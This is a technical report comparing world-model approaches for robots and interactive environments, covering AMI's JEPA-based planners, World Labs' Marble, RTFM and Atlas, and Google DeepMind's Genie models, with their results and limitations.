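These are good results for a system with so little robot data, working in unfamiliar rooms. The samples are small, though. The robot placed the box in 65% of attempts but grasped it in only 25%, even though it has to grasp the box before placing it, so differences between the rows deserve little weight. The lead over Octo with the cup, however, is too large to be luck.

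The team also helped the robot with the longest task, picking and placing, by supplying three goal pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. The team had already divided the task into parts, so the planner only had to find the movements within each part.

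Assran and colleagues describe two further limits. The system learned what "forward" and "left" mean from a single camera, and it becomes unreliable when the robot's base is out of view. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Every goal also has to be a picture, although telling a household robot what to do would be much easier for its owner than photographing the finished job. In one reaching test, the best-scoring action was only about half as long as the correct one, but the robot still arrived because it planned again after each movement.

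### Comparing designs, and training from scratch

In December 2025, Terver, Yang and colleagues compared encoders, predictors and search methods for planners of this kind in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* A later survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), summarizes their finding as that JEPAs support planning because they combine conditioning on actions with prediction in representation space. The improvement over earlier designs can be modest. In a later test with Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the team's model solved 68 of 96 problems, while DINO-WM, an earlier planner co-written by LeCun that uses a frozen image encoder, solved 62.

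LeWorldModel, from March 2026, shows how small such a system can be. It has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours and represents a frame with 192 numbers. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues trained the encoder and the predictor together from raw pixels, using a loss with only two terms, the prediction error and SIGReg. The nearest earlier system that trained both together from pixels needed seven terms, which were hard to balance.

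The team tested it on four simulated tasks. It beat DINO-WM at Push-T and at steering a two-jointed arm, and did slightly worse at moving a cube. It did worst relative to DINO-WM on the easiest task, moving a dot from one room to another. The team suspects that SIGReg is the cause, because the dot's position takes only two numbers to describe and the penalty forces the encoder to spread this information over a round cloud in 192 dimensions.

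*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) repeats the comparison on five tiers of Push-T problems. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 86% on the first tier to 25% on the last. Its average was 64%, compared with 52% for DINO-WM. DINO-WM again did better at moving between rooms.

Maes and colleagues also measured the model's "surprise", the gap between the representation it predicted and the one the next frame produced. Surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, and much less when an object changed colour. In March, LeCun described prototypes that could recognise an impossible event in a video. They may work on the same principle, but AMI has not published their design.

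### What AMI itself has published

The institutions that authors list on their papers are the best guide to who did what.

| Work | Date | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| *V-JEPA 2* | June 2025 | Meta; Mila and Polytechnique Montréal |
| *What Drives Success* | December 2025 | Meta; Inria; École normale supérieure; New York University |
| *LeWorldModel* | March 2026 | Mila and Université de Montréal; New York University; Samsung; Brown University |
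| *H-JEPA* | October 2026 | AMI; New York University; Inria; Brown University |
| *RoboJEPA* | October 2026 | Meta; Mila and Polytechnique Montréal |

Only *H-JEPA* lists AMI as an affiliation. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) points out that all five *H-JEPA* authors do so, whereas most earlier papers by AMI's staff listed their previous employers. The five include LeCun, Rabbat and Balestriero, a professor at Brown who had not publicly announced that he was joining AMI. One of the two lead authors, Wancong Zhang, is a doctoral student at New York University who became an intern at AMI in May. The team released its code with the paper, in line with AMI's promise of open research.

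*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) addresses planning far ahead. It stacks several JEPAs, each with its own representation space, and each step at one level covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. The top level finds a rough route to the goal. The first predicted state on that route becomes the goal for the level below, and so on down to the bottom level, which picks the movements.

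A simulated four-legged robot in a maze reached the goal in 18% of trials with LeWorldModel, an ordinary one-level model. Two levels raised the success rate to 39% and three to 73%, with less computing for planning, but a fourth lowered it to 63%. On Push-T, three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to give the upper levels enough training data.

The experiment also supports AMI's claim that a JEPA can find useful abstractions by itself. In the maze, the higher levels kept the robot's position and lost most of the information about its legs, which swing back and forth too fast to predict over long periods. But this happened only where some things changed much faster than others. In the object-handling tasks, the higher levels discarded little.

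To measure what the separate representations contribute, the team built stacks in which all levels share one representation space. In the maze, the three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as the shared-space version. On Push-T and in a four-room navigation task, the two did about equally well. Dividing a long task into short ones seems to help fairly generally, while extra abstraction helps only in some settings.

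At first, H-JEPA failed completely on video of real robots. In the Droid dataset, the room, lighting and objects differ between recordings but stay the same within each. The encoder learned to represent the room, which is easy to predict, and left out the arm. SIGReg did not prevent this, because the representations of many different rooms can form a round cloud without any information about the arm. The team solved the problem by adding an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains another network to infer the robot's action from two successive representations. The network can't do this if the encoder leaves out the arm.

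With this addition, two levels also did better than one on Droid. The team measured how closely the gripper's planned path followed the path a human operator had taken in the recording. The team did not run H-JEPA on a physical robot but names that as the next step.

*RoboJEPA* is probably not AMI's work, although French Tech Journal presents it as such and calls its central claim the company's most exposed public bet. The paper (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) lists Meta and Canadian research institutions as affiliations, and the code is in Meta's repository. The confusion is understandable because people move between Meta and AMI. Mahmoud Assran, the first author of *V-JEPA 2*, appears on *RoboJEPA* as a Meta researcher, and French Tech Journal reported the same week that he had joined AMI in Montreal.

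RoboJEPA still matters to AMI because it tests whether the shared method improves with size. The team trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on recordings of 12 kinds of robot, on top of a frozen encoder from the V-JEPA line. A curve fitted to the models of up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Abilities appeared in a regular order as training grew: reaching a position, then moving while holding an object, then avoiding an obstacle. Pushing an object to a target required about a hundred times as much computing as reaching a position.

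On a real arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them in 27%. The last figure is well below V-JEPA 2-AC's, but here the robot received only a picture of the final result and had to find the intermediate stages itself. Vision-language-action models that the team tested for reference showed the opposite pattern. One of them, π0.5, succeeded in 53% of attempts at picking and placing but 0% at lifting. Zholus and colleagues do not consider the comparison fair, because π0.5 worked from written instructions and had extra training on Droid.

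The results on physical robots come from Meta. By October 2026, AMI's own evidence consisted of simulations and recorded video, which is reasonable for a company less than a year old. AMI had not yet shown publicly that its new ideas work on a robot.

### Why the planners fail

When a planner of this kind fails, either the search never tried a good action or the model gave a bad action a better score. More computation can fix the search, but bad scoring calls for a better model. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by scoring a known working solution with the planner's own scoring system. If that solution scored better than everything the planner had tried, the search was at fault.

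They applied this test to DINO-WM and to the models that Terver and colleagues had released. On Push-T, the search caused 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of the other model's 28. On Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks such as opening a door, the scoring caused the failures. When the team gave the scoring system pictures of what had really happened, it rated a success above a failure 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the model's predictions in place of the real pictures, that fell to 54%.

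This is mixed news for AMI's approach. Distance in representation space was a sound measure of success, but the model was weak at predicting where an action would lead. On Metaworld, the team solved 127 of 168 tasks without the world model, by averaging the actions in the 30 most similar excerpts from recorded demonstrations and carrying out the result. Letting the model choose among such excerpts solved at most 87. These are small research models, and RoboJEPA gives some reason to expect better predictions from larger ones.

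Other researchers have found information missing from the representation itself. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes "physical representation laziness", in which SIGReg prevents collapse but the encoder still omits physical facts that a planner needs. The remedy is to train the network on those facts directly. This works, particularly when data are scarce, but it gives up part of the method's original appeal, which was that nobody had to specify what the network should learn. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) addresses the loss of unstable motions, in which a small deviation grows quickly, as when a balanced pole begins to tip. Its remedy, similar to the one in H-JEPA, is to require another network to reconstruct a whole sequence of actions from the first and last representations.

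### Missing velocity

In October 2026, *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) described a more basic gap. In LeWorldModel and similar systems, the target of each prediction is the representation of a single frame. A sharp still picture of a ball in the air does not show whether the ball is rising or falling. No encoder, however large, can extract information that the frame does not contain, so the target carries no information about speed.

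Suppose a ball is one metre up, and in the training data such balls are equally often rising and falling by ten centimetres per frame. A predictor given only the current frame cannot distinguish the two cases, so the prediction with the smallest average error is midway between them, with the ball staying still. Planning has a related problem, because a goal picture of an upright pendulum matches both a pendulum at rest and one swinging past at full speed. The planner therefore does not favour the one at rest.

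Zhang and colleagues checked the published LeWorldModel networks on all four of its tasks. Simple statistical models could recover an object's position from the representation very accurately, but did no better than chance on its velocity. This was true even when the models received three successive frames. Three frames do show movement, so the argument about single frames does not explain the result. The tasks may be part of the reason. In Push-T, for instance, the simulator damps motion so heavily that objects hardly coast, and speed scarcely matters.

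Their remedy, TI-JEPA, splits the representation into one part that describes the positions in the current frame and another that describes motion, which the system computes from the differences between recent frames. The predictor has to forecast both. In three simple simulations that required stopping at a target, TI-JEPA finished closer to it than a version that processed one frame at a time, by 23% for a coasting ball, 55% for a pendulum and 64% for a pole on a cart.

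Those gains overstate the advantage over LeWorldModel, whose predictor normally sees three frames. When the team gave the ordinary design three frames, it distinguished opposite directions of motion about as well as TI-JEPA for the pendulum and better for the ball. It did much worse only for the pole on a cart. TI-JEPA did not improve planning on the real Push-T task.

The argument also applies to V-JEPA 2-AC, which encodes each frame separately, and to H-JEPA, which uses LeWorldModel as its bottom level and builds every higher level from single representations of the level below. An inverse-dynamics loss does not make speed recoverable from a single frame either. The lack of speed information probably matters little for a slow arm that stops after every movement, as in Meta's tests, but it would matter much more for a robot that has to catch something or keep its balance. H-JEPA's design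 allows an upper level to summarise several successive frames together, which could capture motion, but the team set this window to one frame in all its experiments.

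## World Labs: generating explicit 3D scenes

World Labs' Marble turns a description or picture of a room into a 3D scene that a person can explore, edit and save as a file. The scene is *explicit* because the file records where things are. AMI's models instead reduce a room to a list of numbers that nobody can view as a scene.

### What goes into Marble

Marble can generate a whole room, including everything behind the camera, from one sentence or one picture. A user can control how the room looks in each direction by supplying pictures marked front, back, left and right, and Marble fills in the transitions between them. It can also work from a few photographs or a short video of a real place.

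World Labs added an experimental tool named Chisel that gives users control over sizes and positions. The user builds a rough room out of boxes and flat planes, or imports existing 3D models, and then describes the style in words. Editing the description changes the style without moving the walls.

Users can also edit a finished scene, for instance by asking for black granite on all the kitchen counters or a stage in place of the back wall. The far corners of a scene are often less sharp than its centre, so Marble lets users select one of these areas and generates more detail there. Another tool joins separate scenes into a larger one.

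World Labs has said little about how the network does this. TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models with new Marble model* (2025), on the September preview, notes that the company had not disclosed the design. The November announcement describes inputs, tools and file formats. Outsiders can inspect Marble's scenes, but without knowing the design they can't trace an error to its cause.

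### How splats become a picture

Marble's most detailed output is a file of Gaussian splats, a format that graphics researchers introduced in 2023. One room takes millions of small, soft blobs, each with four properties:

- its position in the room,
- its shape, which may be a ball, a needle or a flat disc tilted at any angle,
- its colour,
- its opacity, meaning how much it hides whatever lies behind it.

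"Gaussian" refers to the bell curve. A blob is most opaque at its centre and fades towards its edges.

To draw a view, the computer projects every blob onto the picture as a soft-edged ellipse and sorts the blobs by their distance from the camera. At each pixel it then blends their colours from front to back. If c is a blob's colour and α its opacity at that pixel, the pixel's colour is:

C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

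Suppose three blobs overlap at one pixel: a green one in front with opacity 0.6, a red one behind it with opacity 0.5, and a solid white one at the back. Green makes up 0.6 of the final colour. Red blocks half of the remaining 0.4, so it adds 0.2, and white adds the last 0.2. When the viewer moves sideways, different blobs line up and the computer recalculates the colour.

Once the scene file exists, the neural network is no longer needed. An ordinary web browser can draw the scene, and a chair is still in its place when the viewer turns back because the file has not changed.

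### One kitchen, from Marble to a robot simulator

Splats work well for displaying a scene but poorly for simulating collisions. A physics engine needs an exact boundary for each surface, such as a table top, and a cloud of overlapping blobs that fade out gradually has none. Marble therefore also exports meshes, which are surfaces made of joined triangles. One kind closely matches the look of the splats, while the much coarser *collider mesh* is meant for physics.

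A December 2025 tutorial from NVIDIA shows what the mesh is for. It takes a ready-made kitchen and living room from Marble's gallery into Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, in six steps:

1. Download the splats and the collider mesh as two files.
2. Convert the splats into the simulator's own format.
3. Lay a flat ground plane under the kitchen and line up the two, using the wall tiles as a guide.
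4. Correct the size. Next to a cube with one-metre sides, the kitchen turned out to be about half as large as it should be, so the tutorial doubles it.
5. Add the collider mesh, rotate it to match the splats, switch on collisions and make the mesh invisible. The camera then sees the splats while the physics engine uses the mesh.
6. Put in a wheeled robot and drive it around with the keyboard.

When NVIDIA tested the scene before the fifth step, the cube rested on the ground plane but passed through the kitchen. With the mesh in place, the robot collides with counters and furniture. NVIDIA says the process takes hours, while building such a scene by hand often took weeks. The process has since become easier because the simulator can now display splats as a standard feature, according to *NVIDIA's Isaac Sim 6.0 Ships With NuRec Gaussian Splatting*.

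A robot that practised in the kitchen at its uncorrected size would learn the wrong timing as well as the wrong distances. A cup takes about 0.40 seconds to fall from a table 80 centimetres high, but only 0.29 seconds from half that height.

In her June 2026 essay, Li acknowledged that generated scenes can have the wrong scale and surfaces that intersect themselves. If a chair's leg pokes up through its seat, a physics engine can treat the overlap as a collision and fling the leg and seat apart. World Labs also concedes in the essay that the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how things behave in a simulation and in reality, persists. Simulating rigid objects, fluids and cloth together, as a real kitchen would require, still takes orders of magnitude more computation than simulating one kind of material.

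### Why the cup stays where it is

The collider mesh makes the kitchen solid but does not divide it into separate objects. If Marble generates a cup on the counter, the cup and the counter are part of the same fixed surface, so a robot can bump into the cup but cannot pick it up. The splats and the mesh also do not record how heavy or slippery the cup is, or whether it would break.

Robot researchers who use Marble add the movable objects themselves. World Labs' *Scaling Robotic Simulation with Marble* (2025) describes the work of two of them, Abhishek Joshi and Hang Yin. Joshi generated an empty kitchen in Marble, imported a robot arm, a pan, boxes, a microwave and a bin from other software, and steered the arm through a long task by remote control. Yin did the same with a warehouse, adding the arm, a conveyor belt and boxes.

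The case study reports that the time needed to prepare environments fell by over 90%, which is plausible because Marble automates building the rooms. It also lists better transfer to real robots as a result, but describes no trial on a real robot. The researchers left doors and drawers that open for future work.

A static room with added objects is enough for some purposes. World Labs' *Generating the World Layer* (2025) describes how the simulation company Lightwheel uses Marble to turn a single 360-degree photograph into a "digital cousin", a plausible room of the same type as the original, and supplies the physical objects itself. A developer testing whether a robot can cope with kitchens in general needs many different kitchens, which need not be real. A factory testing a robot in its own aisles needs an accurate copy, which is harder to make from one photograph.

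*This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5*, after exploring some of World Labs' worlds in the browser, describes "a weightless world" in which one floats through things. This fits splats without a physics engine. Marble's scenes contain positions but no speeds or rule for what happens next, which is a more severe version of the problem that single-frame JEPAs have with velocity. An action-conditioned JEPA at least learns from recordings what tends to follow a push.

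### RTFM: the same company without the 3D scene

World Labs was also working on a system that stores no 3D scene. *RTFM* (2025) introduced this system, the Real-Time Frame Model, on 16 October, four weeks before Marble opened to everyone. The model takes one or more pictures of a place and generates the picture from the next viewpoint, fast enough for a user to steer. It runs on a single H100, an NVIDIA processor for AI.

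A model that doesn't store the scene will struggle to show the same room when the viewer comes back, because it can use only its earlier frames, and their number grows with every step. World Labs estimates that an ordinary video model would have to produce over 100,000 tokens (here, small pieces of picture) per second for smooth 4K video. To keep the world consistent for an hour, it would have to process well over 100 million tokens of earlier video.

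RTFM avoids this by storing each frame with its *pose*, the position and direction of the camera. To generate a new view, it retrieves only the frames from nearby poses, a technique the company calls "context juggling". When the viewer walks from the garden back into the kitchen, the model receives the old kitchen frames and none of the garden ones. It receives each frame's pose but no explicit data about the shapes of the objects in the frame.

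World Labs' reasons for building RTFM count against Marble. Meshes and splats are formats that engineers designed by hand, and the company thinks such formats do not easily improve with more data and computing power. RTFM learned to draw reflections and shadows just by training on video.

World Labs' *3D as code* (March 2026) makes the opposite case. It compares a model that generates every frame to a language model asked to sort a million numbers directly instead of writing a sorting program. Anyone can read and correct the program, and it gives the same result each time it runs. Similarly, a designer can move a wall once in a 3D scene, and the change appears from every angle. Two players, or two robots, can share the scene. In a frame generator, kicking a ball and deleting a wall are the same type of input, so there is no clear distinction between acting in the world and editing it.

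This argument is convincing about editing and sharing but weaker about behaviour, because a Marble scene, unlike a program, does not specify what will happen. World Labs responds by leaving motion to a simulation engine, which it compares to the chip that runs the code. The essay is therefore defending a scene combined with an engine, and in January 2026 Marble's users had to get the engine from somebody else.

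### SceniX and robots trained in simulation

To fill that gap, World Labs bought SceniX, a robotics and simulation company, on 21 July 2026. World Labs' *Advancing Spatial Intelligence for Robotics* (2026) predicts that the next advances in robotics will come from combining world models, simulation that learns from data, and feedback from real robots.

A week later, World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) presented early results from a system called real-to-sim-to-real. SceniX had been developing the system before the sale, and the account does not mention Marble, the November 2025 product. The results are therefore better evidence for simulation as an approach than for Marble.

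The team starts with a real task and records the robot, its sensors, its surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations. It builds an interactive simulation from these recordings, then checks it by running the same sequence of movements in the simulation and on the real robot and comparing what happens to the objects. The team then produces thousands of variations of the simulation with different lighting, clutter, friction or camera positions, trains a policy in them, and transfers the policy to the physical robot.

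This simulation does cover what happens when a robot pushes something. Examples include bending cables and boxes with moving flaps, which are difficult to simulate. World Labs says no single modelling technique handles them all, so the system combines different ones depending on the task.

World Labs reports five runs in which a robot worked for an hour without a failure or human help. One robot threaded a power cord around a refrigerator, another routed and plugged in a cable, and a third transferred test tubes. A fourth picked single markers out of a pile in one run and single pencils in another. The policies themselves used "zero real-world training data", as the company stresses, but the simulations were built from real recordings, so every new task still starts with work on an actual robot. How much a faultless hour shows also depends on how many attempts the robot made, which the company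 does not state.

A second experiment tested whether simulation can predict which policies will work. A two-armed robot had to pass a cube from one hand to the other. For each saved version of a policy, the team ran 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones, half of each with the cube inside the area covered by training and half with it outside. World Labs reports that policies that did better in simulation also did better in reality, and that they failed in similar places in both.

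Fifty real trials per condition can separate a good policy from a poor one, but not two similar ones. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, fifty trials will usually give a measured rate between 36% and 64%. A developer could therefore use the simulator to discard bad versions early, which would save a lot of time on hardware. It remains uncertain whether the simulator can pick the best of several good versions.

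World Labs ran both experiments itself, and its competitor Runway has similar evidence for the opposite technique. In Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, scores from a model that generates video from starting images correlated at 0.95 with real scores across eight policies. Runway reports that the model outperformed PolaRiS, a simulator that reconstructs real rooms with splats. Runway was also testing its own product, but if the result holds up, a simulator can rank robot policies without explicit geometry. That would weaken Li's claim that nobody can trust a renderer to train a robot.

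### Atlas: one model for frames and 3D

World Labs announced its next model on 1 September 2026. *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as a single network, trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data, that will power future versions of Marble. The network builds its output piece by piece, basing each piece on what came before and forming it by gradually removing random noise. RTFM works in the same way.

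Atlas also uses RTFM's central idea. Each input picture has a position and direction in 3D space, and together the pictures form what World Labs calls a spatial context. A user can place two unrelated photographs some distance apart, and Atlas generates a doorway or corridor to connect them.

Atlas invents less of a scene when it has more photographs to work from. In one of World Labs' examples, it generates an aerial view from a single ground-level photograph of a garden. The garden is accurate, but everything around it is invented. Adding a second photograph makes the neighbouring cottage accurate too, and adding a third does the same for the main house. Atlas can use over a hundred photographs at once.

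Atlas can produce ordinary video, up to a minute long, or an explicit scene. To produce a scene, it estimates the distance from the camera to each visible point, which gives a cloud of points in space, and then fills the gaps to make a complete set of splats (Rubloff, *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*). It can also generate the colour and depth images that a simulated robot's cameras would record. World Labs did this in two large environments, each reconstructed from 24 frames of phone video.

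The evidence for Atlas's quality comes from World Labs. Rubloff reports that outside raters preferred Atlas's camera-controlled video to MiniMax H3's in 75% of comparisons and to Seedance 2.5's in 94%. World Labs also says that Atlas beats specialised models at 3D reconstruction. But the company produced the competitors' results for these comparisons itself, and it published no paper or code with the announcement.

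A World Labs co-founder, posting as jcjohns in a Hacker News discussion started by johnsutor (2026), wrote that the company "isn't betting exclusively on explicit 3D". The co-founder was correcting one of the readers who had taken Atlas as further proof that it was committed to explicit 3D, and added that Atlas had generated many of the published results as frames, with no underlying 3D scene. Atlas can also keep a room consistent this way, and it outputs explicit 3D only when a user asks for it.

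World Labs was already pursuing both approaches in January 2026, and Atlas merges them, so this may be less of a retreat from Marble than it looks. It still seems at odds with Li's essay from three months earlier, which faulted renderers for having no explicit understanding of 3D structure. The company no longer treats explicit geometry as necessary for keeping a world consistent, if it ever did. It has not disclosed Marble's design, so outsiders can't tell how large a change this is.

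*3D as code* argues that people and programs need a scene they can open and edit. That argument still holds, and if anything, World Labs relied on it more by the end of the year. The company's *Research & Insights* page dates the general release of Atlas, with tools for developers, to 12 November 2026. According to World Labs, those tools convert splats into meshes for games and connect to the 3D program Blender. A week before the release, the company had introduced Frameboy, a way to explore Atlas's worlds in real time. RTFM had offered real-time exploration a year earlier. Atlas is therefore better described as an extension of the January position than as a break with it.

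Atlas does less to add behaviour to a scene. A participant in the Hacker News discussion noticed that time seemed to stand still in the videos whenever the camera moved. The co-founder pointed to one example with moving cars and another with waves, but agreed that motion needed work, and placed Atlas somewhere between a renderer and a simulator. The co-founder also contrasted Atlas, which takes exact camera positions, with Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which responds to key presses. Exact camera positions give a film director precise control over the shot, but they don't help a robot push the cup.

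## Google DeepMind's Genie: generating interactive video

Genie 3 generates a video one frame at a time, and each new frame depends on the keys the user is pressing. Unlike Marble, it can show things moving. Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an interview with the researchers who lead the project, gives the example of a ball that rolls when the user bumps into it. But Genie 3 keeps no scene file, so once the ball has rolled out of view, the earlier frames are the only record of where it is.

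Google DeepMind has published a full method only for the first Genie, from February 2024. That model generated small images and was far too slow to play, but it solved a problem that anyone training a world model on ordinary video faces.

### The original Genie

The internet has plenty of videos of people playing games, but they rarely record which buttons the players pressed. An action-conditioned model needs that information. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, found a way to do without it. They started with more than 200,000 hours of public gaming videos and kept 30,000 hours of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. They then trained three networks:

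1. The *video tokenizer* turns each frame, 160 by 90 pixels, into about 900 tokens, one for each small square of the picture. Each token is one of 1,024 possible codes. A decoder can turn the tokens back into a picture.
2. The *latent action model* looks at successive frames and infers an action for each step from one to the next. "Latent" means that the action is not in the data and the network has to work it out.
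3. The *dynamics model* takes the tokens of the frames so far, plus an action, and predicts the tokens of the next frame. With 10.1 billion parameters, it makes up almost all of the system.

The team trained the dynamics model by hiding at least half of the tokens in its input frames and having it predict them. During play, the model fills in the tokens for each new frame over 25 rounds, and the tokenizer's decoder turns them into an image.

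Like a JEPA, Genie therefore predicts a compressed form of the video rather than predicting pixels directly. But Genie's tokens are trained to hold enough detail for a decoder to redraw the frame, including the leaves on the trees, which a JEPA's encoder may leave out.

Each token also contains information from earlier frames, unlike the encodings of a JEPA that processes each frame separately. When the team tried a tokenizer that processed each frame separately, video quality and the player's control both got worse.

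### Inferring an action from two frames

Suppose two successive frames of a game show a small figure on a flat floor, first in column 3 and then in column 4. The latent action model's encoder takes both frames and outputs only a single code, a number from 0 to 7. Its decoder takes the first frame and the code, and must generate the second frame.

At the start of training the codes mean nothing. From the first frame alone, the decoder can't tell whether the figure will go left, go right or jump, so it makes large errors. It can reduce them only if the encoder uses the codes in a regular way, for instance like this:

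| First frame | Second frame | Code | What the code comes to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure in column 3 | Column 4 | 5 | One step right |
| Another figure, in column 8 | Column 9 | 5 | One step right |
| Figure in column 6 | Column 5 | 2 | One step left |
| Figure in column 6 | Column 6, higher up | 7 | Jump |

No one gave the network the information that players can move right. It uses the same code for the first two rows because "one step right" is a short message that improves the prediction in both.

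The number of codes has to be small. With eight codes, the encoder can send only three bits, far too little to describe a picture. If it could send a long message, it could describe the whole second frame. The decoder would then draw that frame perfectly, but the message would be useless as a button.

After training, the team threw away the encoder and decoder and kept only the eight codes. The player supplies a starting picture and chooses a number for each step. The player doesn't know at first what each number does, but Bruce and colleagues found that each number has the same effect from one picture to another, so the player can learn them like the buttons on a new controller.

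To measure how much control the codes give, DeepMind's researchers had Genie recreate real clips, once with the codes it had inferred from the clip and once with random codes. The versions made with inferred codes were closer to the originals by 1.91 decibels on a standard measure of picture similarity. The difference was 1.33 decibels when the latent action model worked from tokens instead of the original pixels, probably because the tokens had lost some information about movement.

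The team also trained a smaller Genie on videos of robot arms, ignoring the recorded commands, and it still learned codes that consistently moved the arm down, up or left. V-JEPA 2-AC, by contrast, learned from recordings that included the arm's movements.

Unlike a recorded action, a latent code can misrepresent what the player did. The network learns whichever changes best explain the next frame, and these may include an enemy's movement or a scrolling background as well as the player's choice. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) describes an independent re-implementation named GenieRedux and a variant that uses the agent's real actions to remove this uncertainty. The variant works only with data in which those actions were recorded.

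The first Genie could use only the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of game time at ten frames per second. It also needed about a second to generate each frame. Bruce and colleagues named both as limits to overcome, along with the model's tendency to generate unrealistic futures.

### Genie 3: a minute of memory without a stored scene

Genie 2, from December 2024, moved from two-dimensional games to three-dimensional ones. *Game Worlds on Tap* describes it as a latent diffusion model: one network compresses the frames so far, a second predicts the compressed next frame from these and the user's keyboard input, and a third turns the prediction into a picture. Sources differ on how long its worlds stay consistent. *Game Worlds on Tap* says up to a minute before things morph or disappear, while TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* says up to 20 seconds and adds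 that users could not interact with Genie 2 in real time.

Genie 3 can respond in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter's *Genie 3* (2025) gives a resolution of 720p, or about 920,000 pixels per frame. At 24 frames per second, the model has about 42 milliseconds for each frame, and it has to account for the user's latest input and everything relevant that has happened so far.

Google DeepMind reports that Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and that its visual memory goes back as far as one minute. In one example, a user walks around a ruined temple, and the trees to the left of the temple are unchanged at 20 and 40 seconds, although they were out of view in between. A minute at 24 frames per second is 1,440 frames, 90 times as many as the first Genie could use.

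The two figures measure different things. A user who leaves a fountain in a garden and comes back after forty seconds should find the same fountain. After three minutes, the frames that showed it are beyond Genie 3's memory, so the model may have to generate a new one. The garden may still look the same, because each minute of video continues the one before.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter call this consistency "an emergent capability", meaning that it arose from training without a built-in 3D structure. They contrast it with Gaussian splats, which need an explicit 3D representation, and argue that generating frame by frame makes worlds far more dynamic. But generating this way also lets errors build up, as they do when a JEPA plans many steps ahead.

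Users can also change a running Genie 3 world with text prompts, for example by altering the weather or adding a character, which Google calls "promptable world events". The announcement lists several limitations. Agents can perform only a narrow range of actions themselves, and multiple independent characters don't interact reliably. Genie 3's versions of real places are not geographically accurate, and text is often illegible unless the user's prompt specifies it.

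### What Google has not disclosed

Bruce and colleagues withheld the first Genie's trained model and training videos but published its design, network sizes and training procedure. The Genie 3 announcement gives none of these three details, nor does it identify the training data or the computing power needed to run the model. It also does not explain how the model finds the right information from a minute ago. Google has not said whether Genie 3 looks up old frames by camera position, as World Labs' RTFM does, or whether it still learns from latent actions.

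The few public descriptions of the design are consistent but very general. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) compares it to a language model, which also generates its output piece by piece from what came before, and argues that such an expensive model is unlikely to find valuable uses straight away. Jack Parker-Holder made the same comparison in May 2026 in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. He said that classic video generators produce a whole clip at once, while Genie produces each frame before the user's next action is known. TechRepublic reports that Genie 3 incorporates techniques from Google's video generator Veo 3. The announcement praises Veo's grasp of physics but does not say that Genie 3 uses any part of Veo.

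Without the design, outsiders can't tell whether Genie 3's good memory comes from a clever method or from a very large amount of computing. This matters for the comparison with AMI and World Labs because a clever method can be made efficient enough to run on a robot much more easily than brute force can.

### Project Genie in use

Until January 2026 only a small group of academics and creators could use Genie 3. Project Genie, a prototype that opened on 29 January, let the public try it. The user describes a character and a place, and Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro draws a preview that the user can correct. Genie 3 then generates the world from that picture as the user moves around. The W, A, S and D keys move the character, the arrow keys turn the camera and the space bar makes the character jump or rise. Rivas and colleagues noted that the prototype lacked some of Genie 3's abilities,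 including promptable events.

Project Genie runs at 20 to 24 frames per second, according to 9to5Google. DeepMind attributed the 60-second limit on each visit to the cost of the computing power dedicated to each session. The limit also keeps users from going beyond the model's one-minute memory, so trials of Project Genie can't show how consistent a world stays after that.

When the minute is up, the user can download a video but, unlike in Marble, cannot keep the world. According to Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, revisiting a world means generating it again from the same prompts, which can give a different result.

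The consistency of Genie's worlds impressed reviewers most. HotHardware's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie For AI-Generated Worlds, Try It Here* found it much better than in earlier AI imitations of the games Doom and Minecraft, which had almost no memory of places. Starling Lab (2026), at Stanford, started from a 1930s photograph of migrant workers. The scene Genie built around it looked like more photographs of the same place, although all of it was invented. The lab warns that viewers may find it increasingly hard to tell a record from a fabrication.

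Kotaku reports that Jay Peters of The Verge used early access to make playable imitations of Nintendo games, including a version of Zelda with a working paraglider. Google soon began to block some of these, and Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* reports that prompts for Mario-like worlds started to produce a warning about the interests of other companies. Creative Bloq also found the results unimpressive as games, since there was little to do in them except look around. Genie 3 had learned to reproduce the look of a game, but not the goals, scores and consistent rules that a game also needs.

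Control was the other weak point. Rivas and colleagues warned of delays, characters that can't always be controlled, and worlds that depart from the prompt or from real physics. Google's help page lists characters running backwards as a known fault. Road to VR's *Google’s Project Genie Makes Real-time Explorable Virtual Worlds* adds that objects can behave slightly differently each time. Road to VR does not expect a virtual-reality headset version soon, partly because headsets need two views, one for each eye, that fit together exactly. Rendering a second view from a 3D scene takes little extra computation, whereas Genie would have to generate that view.

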